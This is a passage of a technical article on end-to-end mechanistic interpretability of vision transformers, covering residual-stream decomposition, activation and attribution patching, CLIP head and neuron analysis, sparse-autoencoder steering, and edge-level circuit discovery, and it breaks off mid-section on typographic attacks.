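# End-to-end mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers

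## Vision transformers, the residual stream and what counts as a full path

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words in a sentence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the standard design. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a trained network's weights and internal activations to work out what computation it performs. In vision transformers, they have mostly studied one part at a time, such as an attention head, a neuron or the vectors at one layer. In end-to-end work, they try to follow the whole computation from pixels to prediction, and how hard that is depends on the network's architecture.

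### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, and about 86 million parameters, and it represents every patch by a vector of 768 numbers. Given a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the network first cuts it into $224 \cdot 224 / 16^2 = 196$ squares that do not overlap. Each square holds $16 \cdot 16 \cdot 3 = 768$ pixel values, which a learned matrix $E$ maps to the patch's vector, its patch token. The network puts one more vector in front of the sequence, the [CLS] token, which belongs to no patch. It then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens:

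$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{196}E] + E_{pos}$$

Before training, these position embeddings don't indicate that patch 15 is directly below patch 1, so the network has to learn the layout of the grid from data.

Twelve layers follow, each with two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention, in which each head computes for every token its own weighted average of all 197 tokens' linearly transformed vectors. The MLP, or feed-forward block, has 3,072 hidden neurons with a smooth non-linearity (GELU). It transforms each token separately, so only attention lets one patch affect another.

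After layer 12, the network normalises the [CLS] vector, and a linear layer turns it into one score per class, called a logit. A classifier for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 logits. The [CLS] token starts out identical for every image, so information about the image can reach it only through attention. Layer 12's updates to the patch tokens don't affect the prediction, because the linear layer uses only the [CLS] vector.

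CLIP ends by comparing the image with text instead of scoring a fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, with ViT-B/16 as one of several image encoders. A linear map carries the image vector into a space shared with the output of a text encoder, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, scaled by a learned temperature. To classify an image, one writes a caption for each candidate class ("A photo of a {label}." is the default) and applies a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The text encoder in effect supplies the weights of the final classifier, so changing the captions changes the output to be explained, even for the same image.

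### The residual stream as a sum

Both steps of a layer end in "+", and most of the methods for tracing paths depend on that. No block overwrites a token's vector. Each block reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. They also showed that the heads of one attention block are independent and additive, so each head has its own term in the sum. Leaving constant bias terms aside, the [CLS] vector after layer 12 is

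$$z_{12}^{0} = z_0^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big)$$

where $a_{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $\ell$ wrote to the [CLS] token and $m_\ell$ is what that layer's MLP wrote. That makes 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 vectors. The final normalisation divides by a number that depends on all of them together. If one holds that number at its observed value, though, the logit for "goldfinch" splits into 157 scores as well, one for each contributor.

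These are only the last steps of the routes. The term $a_{9,3}$ depends on what head 3 of layer 9 read, and that was itself a sum of earlier contributions to the patch tokens. Elhage and colleagues made the idea exact in a very simple case. Take two attention layers with no MLPs, and hold the attention weights fixed, so that the layers act as matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. Then

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1)x = x + A_1x + A_2x + A_2A_1x$$

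The expansion turns a product of layers into a sum of four end-to-end paths: one that skips both layers, one through layer 1 only, one through layer 2 only, and one through both. Expanding the 24 blocks of ViT-B/16 in the same way would give $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, paths, even without separating heads or patches.

Splitting a vision transformer's computation into a sum of separate paths would be inexact. Elhage and colleagues worked on toy language models with at most two layers, left out layer normalisation, and reported much less success with MLPs. A GELU applied to a sum is not the sum of GELUs applied to the parts, and attention weights change with their inputs. The residual stream in a vision transformer is an exact sum at every point, but each layer's output is a non-linear function of that sum. A path through the model is therefore a claim about influence that researchers have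 to test by measurement.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

The vocabulary for such claims comes from graphs. A node is any unit the analyst treats as one thing, such as a block, a head, a neuron, or a feature (a direction in activation space that is meant to represent one interpretable property). An edge is a connection through which one node influences a later one. It can skip layers, because what a block adds to the stream stays there until a later block cancels it. A path is a chain of edges from input to output, and a circuit is a subgraph of nodes and edges that is supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. If the nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the embedding and the output, ViT-B/16 has 11,611 possible edges. This count again does not distinguish between patches.

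Researchers test which nodes and edges matter by intervening on them. Ablation removes a node or edge by setting it to a reference value, such as zero or its average over a dataset, and measures the effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Activation patching takes the replacement from another input. Researchers run the network on input A and store its activations, then run it on input B with the chosen activation overwritten by the stored one, and measure how much the output changes. Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, did this to a vision transformer and found a single head in layer 11 where patching the [CLS] entry flipped the prediction from tabby cat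 to Border collie. This result doesn't show how information about ears and faces reached that head, and they list the full cat-and-dog circuit among their open problems.

Patching activations from a corrupted run into a clean one ("noising") tests whether they were necessary for the behaviour, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Suppose the behaviour depends on node C, which fires only if both A and B do. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising either alone changes nothing, and denoising either restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late node's activation from a clean run already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Denoising can therefore succeed by restoring one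 cross-section of a circuit, whereas noising everything outside the circuit preserves the behaviour only if the circuit contains the full path.

Path patching tests how two nodes are connected, which neither single-node test can establish. It restricts the replacement so that it reaches only one chosen later node. This can distinguish a case where node A affects the output through node B from one where A affects it directly and B only amplifies or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

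Once someone has proposed a circuit, the usual check is its faithfulness: how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact and reference values replace everything else. A common formula, used for vision transformers by Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

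where $m$ is some measure of the output, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full graph and $\emptyset$ the graph with every node ablated. If the target logit is 8 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 6 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 5/7, or about 71%. The figure depends on the reference value and on the choice of $m$, so percentages from different studies are seldom comparable. It also leaves a good deal open. A faithful circuit need not be the smallest one, and the rest of the network may hold a second route to the same answer. Language models are known to have backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail, which makes the usual ones look less important than they are.

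### Attribution patching and its errors

Exact patching costs one run of the network for every component on every input. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a gradient. Write $M$ for the output measure, $a$ for a node's activation and $\delta$ for the change that patching would make to it. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

and one backward pass gives the gradient for every node at once. Take an activation of three numbers, (1.0, 0.5, 2.0), which patching would turn into (0.0, 0.5, 1.0). The change is (−1, 0, −1). If the gradient of the logit is (0.8, 3.0, −0.2), the estimated effect is −0.8 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.6. The second number has by far the largest gradient and contributes nothing, because it does not change.

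This linear approximation is inaccurate where the true response is curved. Attention is the clearest example. Suppose the [CLS] token attends to only two patches, and the first patch's score is higher by 6. The softmax gives that patch a weight of 0.998, and its slope there is about 0.0025. If patching changes the score difference to −6, the linear approximation predicts that the weight will drop by 0.03, but it actually drops by 0.995. *AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) reports many false negatives of this kind in language models, especially among the keys and queries from which attention computes its scores. To correct them, it recomputes the softmax exactly and linearises only what comes after it.

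Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for individual edges. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching in fourteen pairings of language model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. The estimate for one attention head in GPT-2 was 4.4 times too small, which moved the head from 7th place to 27th, low enough to drop out of a circuit. They trace most of the error to non-linearity in the network downstream of the patched component, so it can't be detected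 by examining the component alone. The leading error term is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, and computing it takes only one more backward pass. Correcting for this term usually helps, but on one task, where the changes in activation were very large, the single-step correction more than doubled the error.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2 and that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so a few exact runs can correct many estimates. All of these measurements come from language models. The errors may well be larger in vision transformers, since their gradients are known to be noisy, and Kim and colleagues correct the gradients before using them.

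### What a full account has to contain

An explanation that really runs from pixels to output needs four things.

A full path needs an account of what each layer represents, in terms a person can check against images. The individual coordinates of the residual stream don't provide one, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to assume that any single coordinate has a meaning.

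The account also has to show how one layer's content produces the next layer's. If it lists edge detectors in layer 2 and dog-face detectors in layer 9, it must also identify which earlier contents the dog-face detectors depend on, and through what operation.

Patches exchange information only through attention, so the account also has to cover which tokens attend to which, why they do, and what passes between them. For example, the model needs attention to combine an ear in one patch with a muzzle in another. An analysis that averages over all the patches may correctly identify what influences what without showing which patches are involved.

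The last part to explain is the read-out, where the final [CLS] vector produces a higher logit for one class than for its rivals or, in CLIP, a higher similarity to one caption than to others. This step is easy to explain because it is nearly linear. The first step is even easier, because the map from pixels to patch tokens is a single known matrix plus a position embedding. The twelve layers between these steps are the hard part.

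### Why images are harder than short texts

Researchers developed most of these tools on sentences such as "The Colosseum is in", which are only a few tokens long. A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens per image, and each of its 144 heads computes a weight for every pair of them, about 5.6 million attention weights in total. Kim and colleagues judge that circuits modeling every token-to-token interaction, as is common for language models, become too large for a person to read. In a typical language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, but image patches attend to each other in both directions, so information can pass from one patch to another and back in the next layer.

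Image patches also don't come from a fixed vocabulary, as words do. Joseph and Nanda give the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 ImageNet classes serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but they work poorly for anything smaller than an object. In their paper on the interpretability toolkit *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) add that many vision models aren't trained to predict labels, so their outputs must be decoded in another way, such as by cosine similarity.

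The lack of a "corrupted" input is perhaps the most awkward of these problems. In text, replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so patching isolates the landmark. But for a given photograph of a tabby cat, there is rarely one of a Border collie in the same pose, light and armchair, and using a different photograph changes nearly every image patch at once. Blacking out the cat introduces a dark shape with sharp borders, which may itself affect the network's response. Many studies instead replace each activation with its average or median over a dataset. This is workable, but it tests what distinguishes the image from a typical one, which is a broader question than what makes it a cat and not a dog.

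### Replacement models

Instead of tracing the network's original units, researchers can trace a replacement model, in which interpretable features take the place of some part of the network's computation. Neurons in vision transformers tend to respond to several unrelated things, whereas only a few features out of a large dictionary are active at a time, so a graph of features can be smaller and easier to read. Sparse autoencoders can rewrite the residual stream at each layer as a sum of features, transcoders can replace the MLPs, and simpler networks can replace whole blocks. The features never reconstruct the activations perfectly. Replacement models commonly keep the remainder, called the error term, as a separate node in the graph so that the sums still match the original network. If much of the influence on a logit runs through error nodes, the readable part of the graph explains little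 of the prediction.

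## What the study of single components finds and where it stops

Much of the research on single heads, neurons and features uses CLIP, because its images and text share a space where researchers can compare any component's contribution to the image vector with a caption. How much this comparison explains depends on which of the component's effects it measures.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

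A component can change a logit directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later blocks add. Let $a$ be the component's output on one image and $\bar a$ a reference value. The direct effect is the change in the logit when $\bar a$ replaces $a$ only in the final sum and every later block keeps its original output. The indirect effect is the change when $a$ stays in the final sum but the later blocks run as if they had received $\bar a$. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change when $\bar a$ replaces $a$ everywhere and the later blocks are recomputed.

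If one holds the final normalisation fixed, the first two add up to the third:

$$\underbrace{M(a) - M(\bar a)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{u\cdot(a-\bar a)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{u\cdot\big(g(a)-g(\bar a)\big)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Here $u$ is the direction in the stream that raises the logit, and $g(a)$ is the sum of everything the later blocks write. The function $g$ can be arbitrarily non-linear.

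Suppose the stream has only two numbers, starting at (1, 0), and the logit equals the first number. Component A writes (0, 2). Component B, one layer later, multiplies the second number by 1.5 and adds the result to the first, so it writes (3, 0). The stream ends at (4, 2) and the logit is 4, with 1 from the starting vector, 0 from A and 3 from B. But if A's output is set to zero, B adds nothing and the logit falls to 1. A therefore has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 3, and a table of direct effects would attribute all 3 to B.

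The terms come from causal mediation analysis, where the cause is usually a change in the network's input and the component is a mediator between the input and the output. Any effect of the input that passes through a component is therefore indirect, so *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a component's influence its "indirect effect". Several papers on CLIP do the same. This indirect effect corresponds to the total effect as just defined.

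### Labelling CLIP's heads with text

The work that set the pattern measured direct effects. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image vector into one term for each token $i$, layer $l$ and head $h$:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the [CLS] token to token $i$, $W_{VO}$ is the head's own linear map, $z$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and $P$ projects into the space shared with text. Adding the terms over tokens gives one vector per head, and adding them over heads and layers gives one vector per token.

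"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" first tests which components' direct contributions to the image representation matter. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14, and from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also changed little. The paper therefore focuses on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, using an algorithm called TextSpan. Given a head's outputs on many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, TextSpan picks the sentence whose direction explains the most variance in the outputs. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats. When each head's output was limited to the directions of 60 chosen sentences, and everything outside those heads was fixed at its average,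 the model still reached 72.8%.

Some heads have a recognisable speciality. The top sentences for one head in layer 22 describe semicircular arches, isosceles triangles and ovals. Another head's describe colours, and those for a head in layer 23 include "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen". Many heads have no such theme. The paper suggests that some of these may have a coherent role only in combination with other heads, which a head-by-head method would miss.

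Waterbirds is a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify birds on the wrong background. Averaging out the direct contributions of the heads labelled as location heads raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst bird-and-background group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries, so the labels account for a good part of the gain but not all of it. On the larger ViT-H/14, the same method raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

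Other vision transformers have no text encoder, and some have pooling steps or windowed attention that complicate the sum. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, dealt with both problems. Their RepDecompose algorithm walks backwards through the computation from the final vector, splits it at every linear operation, and stops wherever it meets a non-linear one. A second algorithm, CompAlign, learns one linear map $f_i$ per component, so that the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's vector for the same image:

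$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

The second term pushes each map towards a pure rotation, so that a component's dominant property stays dominant after the mapping. The maps can be checked on DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, because its own classifier can also supply descriptions to compare against. On average, 18.5% of the ten descriptions per component matched exactly, up from 8% with a single shared map, but most still did not match exactly.

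Balasubramanian and colleagues examined six models and found that many components encode the same property. In the larger Swin and MaxViT models, single components respond weakly to every property but encode properties well in combination. So they scored every pair of component and property instead of giving each component one label. Ablating the ten components most specific to location improved worst-group accuracy on a cleaned-up version of the Waterbirds dataset in all six models, for example from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, which is trained without labels.

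### Neurons and the heads that read them

The small direct effect of the MLPs looks different after the example of components A and B. The later heads have to get their content from somewhere. In a follow-up, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured what an MLP neuron contributes by way of all the later attention heads. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ this second-order effect is

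$$\phi_n^l = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$ and $w$ the vector it writes. The first bracket depends on the image, while the second contains only weights. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, averaging out these effects did the most damage in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects.

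For any one neuron, the effect matters on fewer than 2% of images, and approximating it with a single direction in the image-text space barely changes accuracy. Words can describe that direction, but many neurons mix unrelated things, such as the layer-9 neuron whose description includes "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". To exploit these mixtures in an attack, the researchers looked for words that the relevant neurons associate with a wrong class, then had an image generator add those things to a picture of the right class. Out of 100 such pictures of dogs, about 23 made CLIP choose "deer" over "dog", compared with 6 when the descriptions came from total effects and fewer than 1 for random neurons. The attack succeeded only 5 to 8% of the time on the other four class pairs, and for three of the five pairs the spread across repetitions overlaps with a baseline's.

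Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, later extended the idea to the convolutional version of CLIP, which ends in an attention layer. They treat each pair of a neuron and a head in that layer as a separate path. Only a small fraction of pairs contribute much to the output, and some pairs represent a narrower concept than the neuron alone, which makes their meaning clearer than the neuron's.

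### Duplicates and backups

Total effects can also understate the importance of components that duplicate each other. Suppose that components C and D each write one unit of "yellow feathers" into the stream, and that a later neuron adds $4\cdot\min(1,\,c+d)$ to the goldfinch logit, where $c$ and $d$ are the amounts C and D write. The neuron adds 4 when both components are running and still adds 4 when either one is removed, so each has a measured effect of zero. Removing both reduces the neuron's contribution to zero, so their joint effect is 4.

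Suppose E adds 3 to the logit directly, and F is a backup that adds 3 only when E is missing. E's direct effect is then 3 and its total effect is 0, so its indirect effect is −3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that backup heads in language models make direct and total effects agree much less than one would expect.

CLIP also shows signs of backup behaviour. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated all the layer-9 neurons of ViT-B/32 in the running network, accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged out only the second-order effects of the same neurons, accuracy was lower, at 29.6%, even though this removed only some of the neurons' paths. They attribute the difference to self-repair, since later layers can respond to an ablation but not to an edit of the finished vector. Part of the gap might also arise because the edited vector is unlike any that the network produces by itself. *Size-Matched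 Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a suitable control, comparing ablations with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. In MambaVision, a hybrid of attention and another sequence mechanism, the compensation did depend on the block's content.

The amount of duplication varies a good deal between models. When Balasubramanian and colleagues removed layers' direct contributions one at a time from the last layer back, CLIP's accuracy quickly dropped to zero, whereas the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet held up until more than half the layers' contributions were gone. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies how models answer questions about images that contradict what the models have learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together flipped many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any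 one of the heads alone did not flip the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. Ablating single heads in these models still shifted the logits slightly. Counting only flipped answers misses these partial contributions, so some of the apparent redundancy comes from the choice of measure.

Ablating components in pairs would reveal the C-and-D kind of duplicate, but ViT-B/16 has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so it helps to know where to start. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of ranking heads on a well-studied GPT-2 circuit with three main heads and eight known backups. Ranking heads by single ablation placed a backup above an ordinary head about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Comparing each head's role before and after removing the three main heads raised that to 94%. The method takes the main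 heads as input, so these must already be known.

### Steering with the features of one layer

Most work with sparse autoencoders also considers one layer at a time. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained them on the residual stream of each layer of ViT-B/32, with 49,152 features per layer. They set one feature to a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over a vocabulary of 5,000 words shifted. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared shifts, so a feature that moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words scores about $1/n$. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved all the probability onto a single word.

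A quarter of the features gave access to about 550 of the words, while a quarter of the stream's original coordinates gave access to about 50. This comparison somewhat favors the features, because the dictionary is 64 times as wide as the stream. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the share of steerable units is similar in both. The dictionary's advantage comes from having many more of them.

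They also switched off features to remove unwanted influences. On photographs of celebrities, switching off features for blonde hair in layer 7 or 8 raised worst-group accuracy at telling men from women from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, the best layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% if they accepted some loss in the other groups. To counter typographic attacks, in which a word written on the picture misleads CLIP, they switched off 495 features in the last layer. This raised accuracy on all three typographic-attack benchmarks but lowered it by 0.7 points on ImageNet. The method beat an earlier defence by one point on one of the three benchmarks and did worse on the other two. Combining the two defences worked at least as well as using either alone on all three.

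Later work has made steering easier to apply without changing its scope. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers the [CLS] token without labels. With a sparse autoencoder on only the final block of the larger ViT-L/14, it improved accuracy on all three datasets tested. Kim and colleagues write in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* that most feature studies of vision transformers have been limited to the late layers.

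### What remains open, and when it matters

None of these methods identifies what makes a component fire. The images that activate a head labelled "location" show what its output correlates with, but not which earlier features it depends on. The heatmaps don't show this either. Gandelsman and colleagues show that the tokens over the Eiffel Tower push a head's output towards "Photo taken in Paris, France", but these tokens come from late in the network, after many rounds of attention have mixed information from different patches. Balasubramanian and colleagues state that their token contributions refer to a component's input, not to the image.

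Steering raises the same question as A and B, which is how later parts of the model use an output. About nine in ten of the sampled features scored below the threshold. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such features may not affect the output, may work only alongside others, or may have no matching word in the vocabulary. Scoring one feature at a time can't distinguish between these explanations. It is just as hard to tell from single scores whether parts combine or duplicate one another, as C and D show. The second-order method also treats neurons separately, and Gandelsman and colleagues note that a neuron writing towards "dog" may not fire if another is writing towards "frog", which would weaken their attack.

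Many purposes don't require tracing indirect routes. One forward pass yields every direct contribution, and these are exact when the normalisation is held fixed, whereas attribution patching only estimates effects. The Waterbirds repair edits only the final sum, so indirect routes don't affect whether it works. Someone who wants a classifier to rely less on backgrounds may not need to know how the location heads recognise a beach. Tracing paths is more useful for explaining why the network made a particular mistake, or for checking whether a second route will cause the same mistake again after a repair.

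There is no sharp line between studying single components and studying paths, since a neuron's second-order effect, which passes through a later attention head, is already a short path. ViT-B/16 has about 2.4 million pairs of a neuron and a later head, and adding one more head to the chain gives about 97 million chains. With the attention weights held fixed, each of these chains is a product of known matrices, but a chain through another MLP is not, because the MLP is non-linear. The second-order formula also leaves out a neuron's influence on the queries and keys of later heads, which determine where those heads attend.

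## Circuits made of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks

Circuit discovery starts with every connection between heads and MLPs and removes as many as it can without losing the prediction, instead of building up paths one head at a time. Until recently, researchers had pruned connections this way only in language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to vision transformers with a method called Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD).

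### The graph and the corrupted images

The nodes in Vi-CD's graph are the embedded input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. An edge runs from each sender to every later receiver. If every head had its own incoming edges, ViT-B would have the 11,611 edges counted earlier. But Vi-CD gives each attention block a single input node, which all 12 heads share, while each head still sends its output separately. This cuts the edges into attention from 10,440 to 870. With the 1,014 edges into MLPs and the 157 into the logits, the total is 2,041. Because the heads share an input node, the circuit can't show which head in a block uses an incoming signal. It also doesn't distinguish between patches.

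Vi-CD also requires a corrupted version of each photograph. Żukowska and colleagues use ForAug, a dataset built by segmenting the object in an ImageNet photograph and using an inpainting model to fill the hole with plausible background. For example, a photograph of a zebra on a savannah becomes one of an empty savannah. For each class, they use 128 images that the model classifies correctly.

### Pruning edge by edge

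Let $x$ be the original image and $\tilde x$ the inpainted one. Each receiver $v$ gets the input

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $r_u$ is what sender $u$ writes to the stream, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. An edge in the circuit carries the sender's current output, and every other edge carries its output from the inpainted image. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, whose definition of faithfulness Vi-CD adopts, point out that the current output may differ from the one in an undisturbed run, because some of the sender's own inputs may be corrupted.

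Vi-CD takes its pruning procedure from ACDC, a method for language models. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes how ACDC works backwards from the output, with a separate forward pass for every edge. Vi-CD corrupts one edge at a time and measures how much the target class's logit changes. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted while the search continues.

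Suppose a toy graph has an input I, a head A, an MLP B and a zebra logit. The input sends 3 for the zebra photograph and 1 for the inpainted one. A copies the number it reads, B reads I and A together and writes $2\cdot\max(0,\,s-4)$, where $s$ is their sum, and the logit adds up what I, A and B send it. On the photograph, A writes 3, B reads 6 and writes 4, and the logit is 10. On the inpainted image, A writes 1, B writes 0, and the logit is 2. With a threshold of 3, the search proceeds as follows:

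| Edge tested | Logit before | Logit with the edge corrupted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I → logit | 10 | 8 | cut |
| A → logit | 8 | 6 | cut |
| B → logit | 6 | 2 | keep |
| A → B | 6 | 2 | keep |
| I → B | 6 | 2 | keep |
| I → A | 6 | 2 | keep |

The circuit contains four of the six edges and gives a logit of 6. By the faithfulness formula from the first section, it recovers (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 50%, of the effect. Żukowska and colleagues instead measure faithfulness by accuracy, the share of the class's images that the circuit still classifies correctly. If the strongest rival class has a logit of 5, the toy circuit still predicts "zebra" and scores 100% on that image. Accuracy is a lenient test because it doesn't detect drops in the logit that leave the predicted class unchanged.

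### EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, is a faster method from work on language models that applies attribution patching to edges. Its score for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. The same sender can therefore have a high score for one receiver and a low one for another. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

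EAP fails where the gradient is zero. The duplicate yellow-feather components C and D from the previous section are an example. Together they add $4\cdot\min(1,\,c+d)$ to the goldfinch logit. When both are active, $c+d$ is 2 and the function is flat, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero, even though cutting both removes all 4 units.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted one and the clean one. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), computes

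$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embedded clean and corrupted inputs. If $c$ and $d$ both rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the way, the slope is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second. With many steps, the average is close to 2, so both edges get a score of about 2 in size, and together these account for the full effect of 4.

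Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six language tasks they tried. When EAP selected 100 or 200 edges for subject-verb agreement, no circuit remained after they removed nodes without a connection to the input or output. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the task depends on.

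Sequential pruning removes C's edge because cutting it changes nothing, then keeps D's edge because cutting that too would lose 4. EAP-IG would keep both edges, while sequential pruning keeps only whichever it tests last. The smaller circuit works just as well, but it is not necessarily a fuller explanation, because it leaves out a component that the full network also uses.

### How small the circuits are

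Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and on the ViT-B/32 version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They ran EAP and EAP-IG on the same simplified graph. On the supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. Its circuits were roughly ten times sparser than EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy. EAP did little better than removing edges at random, and varying the number of EAP-IG steps from 3 to 10 barely mattered. The pattern was the same on OpenCLIP.

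These results are good evidence that edges can be pruned heavily in vision transformers, and that gradients are a poor guide to which ones to prune. They are weaker evidence that a circuit recognises its class, because each circuit was tested only on images of that class. A zebra circuit that raised the zebra logit for every image would also pass. A further experiment partly answers this objection. Żukowska and colleagues report that merging the circuits of two classes, without further training, produces a circuit that can tell images of those classes apart. They also report that circuits mined directly to separate two classes reuse many of the same edges.

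Related classes also share more edges. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlaps most with those for other dogs, such as Cardigan corgis, and the circuit for revolvers overlaps most with those for rifles and assault rifles. This overlap may not mean that the model recognises similar classes by the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. Running each corgi circuit on images of the other breed would test more directly whether the two share a mechanism.

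### Typographic attacks, by edge and by head

A more practical test is whether a circuit helps repair the model. For typographic attacks, Żukowska and colleagues reversed the usual roles of the images, using the picture with a misleading word on it as the clean input and the original photograph as the corrupted one. Pruning therefore kept the edges that carry the word's influence. They extracted circuits for 13 words that often fooled OpenCLIP, such as "orange" and "espresso".

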